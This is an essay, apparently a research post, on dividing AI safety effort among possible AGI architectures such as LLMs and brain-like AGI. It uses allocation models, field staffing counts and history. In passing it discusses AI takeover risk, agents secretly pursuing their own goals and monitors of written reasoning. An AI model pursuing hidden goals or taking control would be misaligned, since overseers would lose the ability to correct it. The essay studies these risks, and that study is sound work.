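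Forethought also considers how valuable a future the work would protect. It roughly estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mostly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Taking this into account would lower a tenfold multiplier to around seven, which is a small correction given how poorly the multiplier is known. The estimates are also shaky, and Forethought says it could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

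A bigger problem for the multiplier is that growth in the field helps with a late-arriving design only if some of the new researchers work on it. Suppose that by 2045 ten times as many people work on LLM safety but only twice as many work on brain-like AGI. An hour of work today on brain-like AGI would then lose half its value rather than nine tenths.

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* describes safety researchers who say there is at least a 50% chance that AGI will have a design unlike today's, but who talk and act as if it will certainly resemble an LLM. Byrnes charitably suggests that they find the LLM case more urgent and easier to work on. The allocation model gives a rough idea of how strong these reasons would have to be. If a whole field thought the chances were even and spent 95% of its effort on LLMs, that split would be right only if advance work mattered 19 times as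 much for LLMs as for other designs, which is more than any of the multipliers above.

### Other kinds of returns

This result depends on progress growing with the logarithm of effort. If progress grows with the square root of effort instead, quadrupling effort doubles progress. A little more effort is then worth w/(2√x), so the ideal shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. For weights of 70/20/10, the squares are 4,900, 400 and 100, and the ideal division is about 91/7/2.

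An additional researcher's choice of architecture also matters much less. At 95/4/1, a little extra effort on brain-like AGI or the alternative is worth only 1.4 times as much as on LLMs, compared with 7 and 14 times before. The field that thinks the chances are even but puts 95% of its effort into LLMs needs a multiplier of only about 4.4. Someone who believed in square-root returns could therefore defend concentrating heavily on LLMs without thinking that LLMs were nearly certain or the situation extremely urgent.

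If returns don't diminish, all effort should go to the design with the greatest weight, as in the example with 100 equally useful researchers.

Returns can even increase at first, because a person who works alone on an unfamiliar design has nobody to point out mistakes or suggest a better method. Suppose a group achieves almost nothing until it has five members, so that the fifth adds far more than the first. If a field of 20 people split 14/4/2, the six people in the two smaller groups would accomplish very little. The field would probably do better with 15 people on LLMs and five on brain-like AGI, leaving the alternative until it had grown. A field of 200 could split 140/40/20 without this problem. A small field may therefore do better to work on fewer architectures than a large one would, even if the probabilities are the same.

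Returns may also diminish at different rates for different designs. Each new LLM brings new behaviour to study, so returns on LLM research might diminish fairly slowly. Work on a design that doesn't exist could run out of useful questions sooner, although the first few people would have many to choose from. Byrnes noticed something like this in his own work. By the start of 2025 he felt he was getting less and less from further neuroscience, so he turned to applying what he had learned to the alignment problem.

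### When work on one design helps with another

The examples so far have assumed that no work carries over. Consider just two designs, A and B, whose weights add up to 1. Let x be the share of effort on A, and let t be the transfer from A to B. Work on B does nothing for A. The total useful effort on B is then (1 − x) + tx, or 1 − (1 − t)x. With logarithmic returns, the aim is to maximise

w_A ln x + w_B ln(1 − (1 − t)x)

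At the best division, moving a little effort either way makes no difference, so

w_A / x = w_B(1 − t) / (1 − (1 − t)x)

Multiplying out and using w_A + w_B = 1 gives

x = w_A / (1 − t)

All effort should go to A once this reaches 1, which happens when t = 1 − w_A = w_B. So if B has a weight of 30%, nobody should work on it directly once 30% of the work on A carries over to B.

| Transfer from A to B | Best share for A if its weight is 70% |
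|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 30% or more | 100% |

The threshold is surprisingly low because the first work on B is the most valuable, and transfer provides it without any direct work on B. But the result doesn't show that a field can ignore brain-like AGI, because transfer has so far been measured only for designs closely related to today's LLMs.

Transfer from B to A is a reason to put more effort into B. If a share s of the work on B is also useful for A, the best share for A falls by w_B × s/(1 − s), as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. With 20% transfer both ways, A should get 80% of the effort instead of 88%. Research on an unlikely design is therefore more worthwhile if it also produces something LLM researchers can use, such as a better account of how learning on the job changes an agent's goals.

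Researchers can also choose work that transfers well. Suppose ordinary LLM safety work has only 5% transfer to brain-like AGI, so the best division is about 74/26. Another kind of LLM project achieves 10% less for LLMs but has 40% transfer. With these illustrative numbers, putting everyone on the second kind of project would do as much good as keeping the ordinary projects and increasing the field's total effort by 25%. A funder who cares about several architectures might therefore do more good by changing which LLM projects it supports than by moving money away from LLMs.

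### What else affects the weights

#### How hard the problem is

*Timelines to what?* points out that research for later scenarios has to speculate about a situation that may be quite different from the present. For instance, nobody can run an experiment on a brain-like AGI. Researchers may be tempted to give such designs less effort because progress on them is slow.

With logarithmic returns, however, slow progress alone doesn't change the best split. If every hour on brain-like AGI achieves half as much, doubling the effort still adds as much progress as before, so its best share stays the same. With square-root returns, the same slowdown would halve its share relative to the others. Under either curve, a real chance that the problem can't be solved in advance should reduce the weight given to brain-like AGI, because the effort would then achieve nothing.

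#### How dangerous the design is

Byrnes and Forethought both suggest that today's approach might be unusually safe because LLMs learn from human text. That is a reason to put more effort into other designs than their probabilities alone would justify.

But safety work matters only to the extent that it reduces the danger. Suppose LLMs have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and research could halve it, while another design has a 40% chance and research could cut it by only a tenth. Work on LLMs would then lower the risk by 5 percentage points if they came first, while work on the more dangerous design would lower it by 4 points if that design came first.

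#### How much time there will be later

Researchers might be able to put off work on a distant design until it is closer and they know more about it, but only if they will have enough warning. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like system could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with only 0–30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs.

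Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in one year. If Byrnes is right, safety researchers who waited for the first impressive brain-like system would have very little time to catch up, so the work would be urgent even if the system was decades away. Suppose that urgency made advance work on brain-like AGI five times as important, while LLMs kept their tenfold multiplier. The weights would be 700 for LLMs, 100 for brain-like AGI and 10 for everything else, and brain-like AGI's ideal share would rise from 3% to 12%.

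#### Who is doing the work

Individual researchers should also consider their own skills. At 95/4/1, with logarithmic returns and no urgency multiplier, a researcher should prefer working on brain-like AGI to working on LLMs by a factor of seven if they are equally good at both, but should stay with LLMs if they are ten times as productive there.

Herd thinks his background helps him see which human abilities LLM agents lack and what would happen if developers added them. Byrnes has had to choose between work he was good at and work he considered more important. In *My AGI safety research*, he compares his neuroscience research in 2024 to zipping down a street, and trying to solve the alignment problem in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscience has plenty of experimental evidence, and its questions definitely have answers. He chose to work on alignment because he thought solving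 it would do more good.

#### Whether the work could do harm

Safety research on an unfamiliar design can also help people build it. While he was a neuroscientist, Herd left some of his theories about human thought unpublished for this reason. He now thinks they wouldn't have sped up brain-like AGI, because LLMs have overtaken approaches based on the brain. The allocation model leaves out this danger. A safety project that made a poorly understood design noticeably more likely to come first could have much less value than its weight suggests, or even negative value.

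### Whether the first AGI is the right target

The definition of weight assumes that the first architecture is the one that matters. Herd has a good reason to concentrate on an early system, arguing in *My research agenda and work* that the first AI able to take control of the future is the most crucial one to align. If that system takes over, nobody will get a chance to make a later one safe.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls the period before a new paradigm arrives "a lesser problem", which most safety researchers are already working on. He is more worried about the much more powerful systems that follow, and wants to prepare for them. On this view, it would matter less that an LLM was the first AGI if a brain-like system overtook it a few years later.

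These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both systems could be dangerous. It is hard to know how much of the safety work on the later system people could leave to the earlier one. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that making superintelligence safe might require a great deal of work in very little time, so people should try extremely hard to automate that work, even though this could fail in many ways.

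*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual plan. Developers check that their AI agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own, then use them to build the safety case for the next generation, and so on. Once agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over most of the research. The paper argues that even honest agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, because much of alignment research is hard for anyone to check. A change of architecture would probably make this worse, since people would have less experience of their own to check the agents' conclusions against.

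One way to include later systems in the allocation is to adjust the weights for them. Suppose the weights start at 70/20/10, and in half the cases where an LLM comes first, a brain-like AGI soon follows and poses a new danger. Suppose also that the LLMs have a 60% chance of solving the safety problem by then. Early work on brain-like AGI matters in the remaining 40% of those cases, which adds 70 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14, to its weight. LLMs keep their full weight because they still have to be safe, and trustworthy enough to do the research. The weights become 70/34/10, so the ideal division of effort is about 61/30/9.

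Brain-like AGI's share would return to 20% if the LLMs were certain to solve the problem and rise to 41% if they were certain to fail. How well AI can do safety research therefore affects the allocation about as much as a large change in the odds that a given design comes first.

Early work might be useful even if AI does most of the research. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could give an unfinished research agenda to future AIs that do research, as a starting point. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. A small group could therefore help by mapping out the main safety problems of brain-like AGI, even if it solves none of them. This also weakens the case for a large urgency multiplier, because research that needs decades to finish can still be useful if AGI comes soon.

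### How much the exact probabilities matter

Byrnes has suggested that if people study every plausible kind of AGI, it doesn't matter much exactly how likely each one is. The allocation model can test this by comparing different divisions of effort when the true probabilities are 70/20/10. The table gives the share of effort each division wastes. A figure of 8%, for example, means an ideally divided field could do equally well with 8% less effort.

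| Division between LLMs, brain-like AGI and the alternative | Logarithmic returns | Logarithmic returns, with tenfold urgency for LLMs only | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 26% | 59% | 38% |
| 50/30/20 | 8% | 41% | 22% |
| 70/20/10 | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 85/10/5 | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| 95/4/1 | 29% | under 1% | 1% |
| 99.8/0.1/0.1 | 72% | 8% | 7% |

The first column supports Byrnes quite well. A field that wrongly believed the probabilities were 50/30/20 would waste only 8% of its effort, whereas one that worked almost entirely on LLMs would waste 72%. Having some people work on each design matters much more than getting the probabilities exactly right. But the probabilities still matter, since dividing effort equally would waste about a quarter of it.

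The other columns are less favourable to him. If LLMs are the only urgent architecture, or if returns diminish slowly, a field that devotes 95% of its effort to LLMs wastes almost nothing, and spreading effort too widely becomes the bigger mistake. Showing that the field divides its effort badly therefore requires evidence about urgency and returns, as well as about which architecture is most likely.

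A funder without that evidence could look for a division that does reasonably well in every column. With these numbers, 85/10/5 wastes at most 7%, compared with up to 29% for 95/4/1 and 20% for 70/20/10. A field at 95/4/1 could reach 85/10/5 by moving only a tenth of its effort, which would more than double the work on brain-like AGI and multiply the work on the alternative by five.

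## The causes and risks of concentration, and ways to reduce them

The case for moving some safety research away from LLMs depends on how the field divides its effort now, which nobody has measured directly. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that over 95% of the field treats LLMs as the path to AGI, including nearly everyone at the leading AI companies, the government institutes that test AI, and several think tanks and funders.

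As a quick check, he opened the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post their work. He scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that neither concerned today's LLMs nor assumed they would scale to superintelligence. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, because even if one post in ten were about something else, 20 LLM posts in a row would occur about 12% of the time.

### What counts of people and money show

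The most detailed public count is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which the consultancy Arb Research compiled from papers, forum posts and social media. It estimates how many full-time staff work on many of the agendas it lists.

| Work | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting models to improve their behaviour) | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering the algorithms inside networks | 100–200 |
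| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Safety of groups of AIs and their place in society (six agendas added together) | 40–65 |
| Theory (eight agendas added together) | 14–73 |
| Brain-like AGI | 1–5 |

The theory row leaves out agent foundations, for which the review gives no figure, and some people may appear in several rows. Even so, brain-like AGI has at most 1% as many people as iterative alignment. The imaginary field in the earlier allocation example seemed to neglect brain-like AGI even though it gave it 4% of its effort.

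The largest estimate, over 500, is also the hardest to interpret. Arb Research says it is right only "in some sense", and it covers teams at AI companies that train models to behave well. A company would need those teams even if it were certain that its next architecture would be different. But the gap is still large without them, since at least 20 times as many people work on reverse engineering alone as on brain-like AGI.

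Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review, used only public information and left out policy work. It says the review mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so the review probably undercounts early theory and private research. One of the listed groups commented that its entry included three titles and a critique that didn't exist, apparently written by an LLM. The group didn't know how many other entries had this problem.

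More fundamentally, the review sorts research by method instead of by architecture, so it can't show how many interpretability researchers expect AGI to be an LLM, or how much of their work would carry over to a different architecture. Figures for the field's growth have the same problem, because the field could double in size without anyone new working on brain-like AGI.

The review has even less information about money, because it names funders but seldom gives amounts. It lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a funder of more than a dozen agendas, including unconventional ones outside LLM research, such as a mathematical theory of learning agents. Brain-like AGI has one listed funder, the Astera Institute, and one named researcher, Byrnes.

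The counts therefore support Byrnes's claim that very few people work on his kind of AGI. They can't confirm the 95% figure, which is partly a claim about what people believe.

### Plans that don't match stated beliefs

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* describes a mismatch between researchers' stated probabilities and their plans. Some people who said that scale might not be enough still seemed to assume it was when they estimated when powerful AI would arrive, how much computation it would need and how it would behave. This is only Byrnes's impression, and he says he hadn't done a survey.

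Byrnes's charitable explanation is that the LLM case is more urgent and easier to work on. He also offers an uncharitable one, that some people may not really believe the probabilities they give. If so, he thinks they should sort that out.

Someone could test these explanations by asking a researcher what other people should work on. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that the first AGI will use another design, and who chose LLMs only because that work is urgent and suits their skills, should be glad if more people prepare for other designs. They should also be able to name a result that would make them change direction. If they think work on other designs is a waste of anyone's time, their real estimate is probably well below 50%.

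### Why researchers choose the same architecture

A researcher can believe the stated probabilities and still have good personal reasons to work on LLMs. A student can download a small LLM and begin an experiment the same week, but nobody can run an experiment on a brain-like AGI. AI companies employ many safety researchers and want them to work on the systems the companies sell.

LLM research also produces results faster, which makes it easier to publish papers and renew grants. Arb Research counted 44 publications in a year on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and six on brain-like AGI. A funder choosing between two applicants may reasonably prefer the one with more results, and will more easily find an expert to judge that application.

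These causes reinforce one another. Newcomers need supervisors, and when at most five people work on an agenda, they can't supervise many. Those who instead learn to study LLMs become the next supervisors and grant reviewers. Over time, the field could become more concentrated even if no one changed their mind about the first AGI.

#### Kitcher's model

The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed how scientists divide themselves between methods in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his main example, scientists can use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. Each method is more likely to work if more people use it, but each additional person helps less. The community may do best if some people use the less promising method, although each scientist would rather be using the method that succeeds.

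The same reasoning applies to architectures. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs have an 80% chance of coming first and a rival has a 20% chance. There are 20 safety researchers, and if n of them have prepared for the design that comes first, they have an n/(n + 5) chance of making it safe. If they succeed, they share the credit equally. Work on one design doesn't help make the other safe.

| Researchers on LLMs / rival | Chance of making the first AGI safe | Expected credit for each LLM researcher | Expected credit for each rival researcher |
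|---|---|---|---|
| 20/0 | 64% | 3.2% | – |
| 19/1 | 67% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 15/5 | 70% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10/10 | 67% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

If everyone works on the likeliest design, the field has a 64% chance of success. If each person wants credit, one will do slightly better by working alone on the rival design, leaving 19 people on the likeliest. Nobody else will move, because a second person who switched to the rival would expect only 2.9% of the credit instead of 3.3%. Yet that second move would raise the field's chance of success by nearly two percentage points.

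A 15/5 split between designs is best for the field. Researchers don't reach it because each one's credit depends on the average achievement of everyone working on the same design, while the benefit to the field depends on what one more person adds.

Kitcher concluded from his model that scientists who want credit may spread out more than scientists who all choose the best method. That happens here too, but it moves only one researcher in 20 to the rival architecture, and a small advantage for LLM research can undo it. If better pay and easier access to models are worth as much to that researcher as another 0.2% of the credit, they will go back to LLMs and nobody will work on the rival.

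The example assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In practice, disagreement reduces concentration, because people like Byrnes prepare for an unpopular design when they think it's the most likely one.

#### Strevens and Zollman

Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first draws scientists towards the most promising approach. That is usually good for society, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But a way to make brain-like AGI safe wouldn't duplicate a way to make LLMs safe, so this argument for crowding is weaker in safety research.

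Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulated scientists who repeatedly chose between two options and shared their results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, a few unlucky early ones could lead the whole group to abandon the better option, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more often right.

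In later simulations, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that this happens mainly when it is hard to tell which option is better. The choice of which AI architecture to prepare for may well be such a case. Safety researchers read many of the same websites, and if they all conclude that nobody can usefully study brain-like AGI yet, few people will be left to find out whether that's true.

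### What could go wrong

If safety researchers have concentrated on one architecture and the first AGI uses another, most of their specialised work loses value at the same time. The earlier comparison of four designs suggests that computation thresholds and monitors of written reasoning would lose more value than theory or behavioural tests. The other dangers of concentration begin before the new architecture arrives.

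#### Missed warning signs

Researchers who know only LLMs may not recognise an important result in another part of AI. Byrnes thinks the algorithms behind superintelligence could look like a minor specialism until shortly before they become dangerous. He compares them with probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. It does well on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but most AI researchers pay little attention to it.

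He also says that people trying to replace LLMs often describe their work in safety terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks they are mostly sincere. A robot that adapts reliably to a new room may be safer in that room, but the same ability could make a more general system harder to control. Someone has to understand the design well enough to tell whether a new result makes the system safer or only more capable.

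#### Policy and public debate built around LLMs

A policy designed for one architecture can do harm under another. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes argues that a pause on the largest training runs would probably help if dangerous AI came from scaled-up LLMs, but would probably backfire if dangerous AI required a new algorithm. He guesses that developers who couldn't train larger models would put more effort into better algorithms.

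The size of this effect is very uncertain. Researchers also need computation to test new algorithms, so a broad enough limit could slow both. A pause might give safety researchers more time to study other designs. But if everyone who advised the government expected the first AGI to be an LLM, they might not consider whether the policy would push developers towards something else.

Concentration can also lead people to conclude that there is no danger if LLMs stop improving. Byrnes gives the example of Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*. She agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default and that this would be hard to prevent. She disagreed only with the claim that scaling LLMs would soon bring this about. Many people who saw the title probably assumed that she wasn't worried about AGI at all.

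#### Too few experts when a shift comes

Money can move to a new architecture faster than experienced people can. If each researcher who understands a design can train one newcomer a year, a group of five would need more than four years to reach 100, and a group of 25 would need two. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive at most two years after a brain-like system first looks relevant to AGI.

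Machine learning engineers could learn some things faster than this, but they might still need help deciding which problems matter. The few existing experts would have to train them while also advising governments and continuing their own research.

### Did MIRI prepare for the wrong architecture?

The evidence that MIRI failed to adapt its ideas to deep learning is weaker than its critics suggest. They sometimes use MIRI as an example of what happens to safety research when the technology changes, arguing that it developed its ideas for symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, and never properly revised them when deep learning took over.

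In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), Yudkowsky mocked people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea, pointing out that these networks had failed to produce real AI for 30 years. But he also wrote that traditional symbolic AI wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic remembered him favouring symbolic AI in about 2016, but later looked up the old comments and warned readers that this memory was unreliable.

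According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI made technical research its main focus in 2013, with a highly theoretical agenda. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists its topics, including logical uncertainty (how confident an agent should be in a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to check) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself). Neither question depends on symbolic AI, and a neural network could face both.

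MIRI also responded to deep learning fairly early. In May 2016, about a year before the transformer, it announced that half its team, three people, would spend most of at least the next year on a new machine learning agenda (MIRI, 2016). In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described eight research areas in the agenda and identified choosing the right kind of objective for a learning system as one of the main obstacles.

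*Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* said that this agenda would be more interesting if variants of deep learning succeeded. MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) called it plausible that AGI would have much in common with the machine learning systems of the time. So MIRI had hedged, with both a theory meant for any architecture and a plan for the one that later became dominant.

MIRI made a risky assumption about how people would choose a design. It thought that only a small fraction of possible AI designs could be made safe, and that finding one would probably require methods with a better theoretical basis than machine learning had. Research on such methods could help only if it was ready in time and developers were willing to use it. Instead, companies scaled up neural networks because they worked, although nobody understood them well.

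MIRI's defenders reply that its main argument never depended on the architecture. They think it would be very hard to give any sufficiently powerful system the right goals, and that neural networks make this harder because people train them without understanding how they work. Critics answer that nobody can be nearly certain of disaster without making assumptions about the technology. They are right, since a system that learned human concepts and motives from text could be much less likely to cause a disaster. This objection challenges MIRI's confidence, but it doesn't show that MIRI had prepared for symbolic AI.

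The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a field concentrates on the wrong architecture. MIRI was also much too small to show what a whole field would lose. But the case does show that researchers can study a safer design and still have little effect, because developers choose designs for other reasons.

### Ways to reduce the risk

#### Do work that applies to several designs

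The easiest change would be for researchers to say what their methods assume. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that LLMs might scale to AGI, that they learn broadly human concepts, and that progress is generally smooth. Funders could ask every applicant for a similar list and an explanation of which assumptions would fail for a system with lasting memory or one that never imitated people.

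Researchers would have an incentive to exaggerate how general their work was. A funder could counter this by paying for a small test on an unrelated system, such as a game-playing program, before accepting a claim that the work is general.

Work that applies to every design may also be too general to make any particular one safe. Favouring general methods makes sense when it sacrifices little usefulness, as in the earlier example of an LLM project that gave up 10% of its usefulness for much greater transfer. If the loss were much larger, separate work on each design could be better.

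#### Keep small teams on rival designs

A funder could support permanent teams on a few rival architectures, so that some experts would be available if one of those architectures suddenly improved. Each team could write down the main safety problems, track progress on the design and train newcomers. Four teams of six would need 24 people, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for reverse engineering.

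The Kitcher example suggests that such teams would need better rewards than ordinary LLM projects. At the best division of 15/5, people working on the rival expect half as much credit as those working on LLMs, so the funder would have to roughly double their reward to keep them. Secure jobs and five-year grants instead of one-year grants might do this without doubling anyone's salary.

The main objection is that nobody knows which rivals to choose. Brain-like AGI is one possibility among many, and the successor to LLMs might not fit any of the teams' categories. A team could reduce this risk by studying a feature that several designs share, such as planning with a learned world model.

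Permanent teams can also become attached to their subject. A team funded to study brain-like AGI has a reason to call it likely and dangerous. An outside review every few years would help, although few outsiders may know enough to do it.

#### Keep the dangerous parts private

Herd and Byrnes have both held back ideas that might help people build a new design. Safety research can easily contain such ideas, since explaining why a brain-like system would develop certain motives might involve explaining how it learns. Byrnes reasons that withholding his ideas does little harm if they are wrong, and that publishing them could bring dangerous AI sooner if they are right.

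Whether to publish depends on how much the research improves safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival design has a 20% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while LLMs have a 5% chance of causing one if they come first. The total risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. Suppose also that publishing a safety paper would raise the rival's chance of coming first to 25%. If the paper also halved the danger from the rival, the total risk would fall to about 9%. If it reduced that danger only from 40% to 36%, the total would rise to nearly 13%. Publishing would lower the total risk only if the paper cut the danger from the rival by more than about a sixth.

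These numbers don't include the harm from AGI arriving sooner, which would weaken the case for publishing. They also depend on the authors being able to estimate the effects, which would be very difficult for a design nobody understands.

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* asks AI researchers not to publish ideas that could speed up powerful AI. It also asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on open publications, and notes that companies such as SpaceX publish much less than AI companies do. Byrnes doesn't expect these changes to gain much time. He accepts that some disclosures are worth making because they help safety more than they speed up AI.

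Secrecy makes concentration worse. People are less likely to prepare for brain-like AGI if they can't read the best reasons to expect it, and outsiders can't correct mistakes in research they never see. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could publish the safety problem without the details of the learning algorithm. For example, they could warn that an agent that keeps learning may outgrow its safety training, without explaining how to build one. A few independent researchers could check the unpublished details, though not many people have the expertise.

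#### Agree in advance what would trigger a review

DeepMind has said it would need to fundamentally reconsider its approach after a paradigm shift, but such a promise is more useful if people decide beforehand what counts as one. For example, safety teams could agree to hold a review within a month if either of these happened:

- a system with a new learning method matched an LLM on a difficult task after a hundredth of the training;
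- several leading researchers on one design stopped publishing at about the same time.

They should also agree on what the review can change. For example, it could be allowed to move 10% of the staff to the new design for six months, so that a warning has some effect even if managers are busy with the next LLM.

Most alarms might be false. Suppose that a real shift begins in 5% of years, and that the signs appear in 80% of those years and in 10% of the others. Over 100 years, the signs would appear in four years with a real shift and in nine or ten without one, so only about 30% of the alarms would be correct. An alarm would therefore justify a review, but not abandoning LLM research.

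A more serious objection is that the signs might come too late. Byrnes thinks a single training run could take a brain-like system from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent. The developer might also keep its results secret, perhaps for safety, as Byrnes recommends. If so, no public sign would appear, and only work done beforehand would help.

#### Use aligned AI to study its successors

The most attractive argument for accepting concentration is that if developers can make LLMs trustworthy, the LLMs could help with safety research on the next architecture. A small field could then concentrate on LLMs first and use them to work on later problems, so it would have less need to prepare for every design in advance.

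Checking the results may be the hardest part to speed up. Suppose AI makes both capability and safety research on a new design ten times faster, so that two years of work takes about ten weeks. If people still need six months to check whether the safety research is correct, they will finish long after the developers do.

Byrnes, who expects LLMs to remain tools, doesn't think AIs of the new kind could do the research instead. He thinks that once they were good enough to contribute to alignment research, they would find inventing superintelligence much easier.

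#### Influence which design gets built

People could try to make a safer architecture come first, rather than prepare for whichever one arrives. Some already work on alternatives for this reason. Arb Research's review lists Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would model the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Others might prefer to keep LLMs in the lead because they think imitating people makes LLMs safer than a system that learns from reward.

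Developers would need a reason to choose the safer design if it was less capable or more expensive. Governments have sometimes persuaded or required other industries to switch to safer technologies. The 1987 Montreal Protocol led manufacturers to replace the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. However, relatively few companies made those chemicals, and they developed substitutes that did almost the same job. By contrast, a question-answering system is a poor substitute for an agent if the customer wants something that can run a business.

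Choosing between designs also requires comparing their dangers, which nobody can do well yet because several of the designs don't exist. A wrong choice could be worse than making no choice, particularly if it moved talented people from a familiar design to one that nobody knew how to control. An agreement between the largest AI companies might keep them all on LLMs, but if Byrnes is right about how little computing power a brain-like AGI needs, a small group that never signed could build one anyway.
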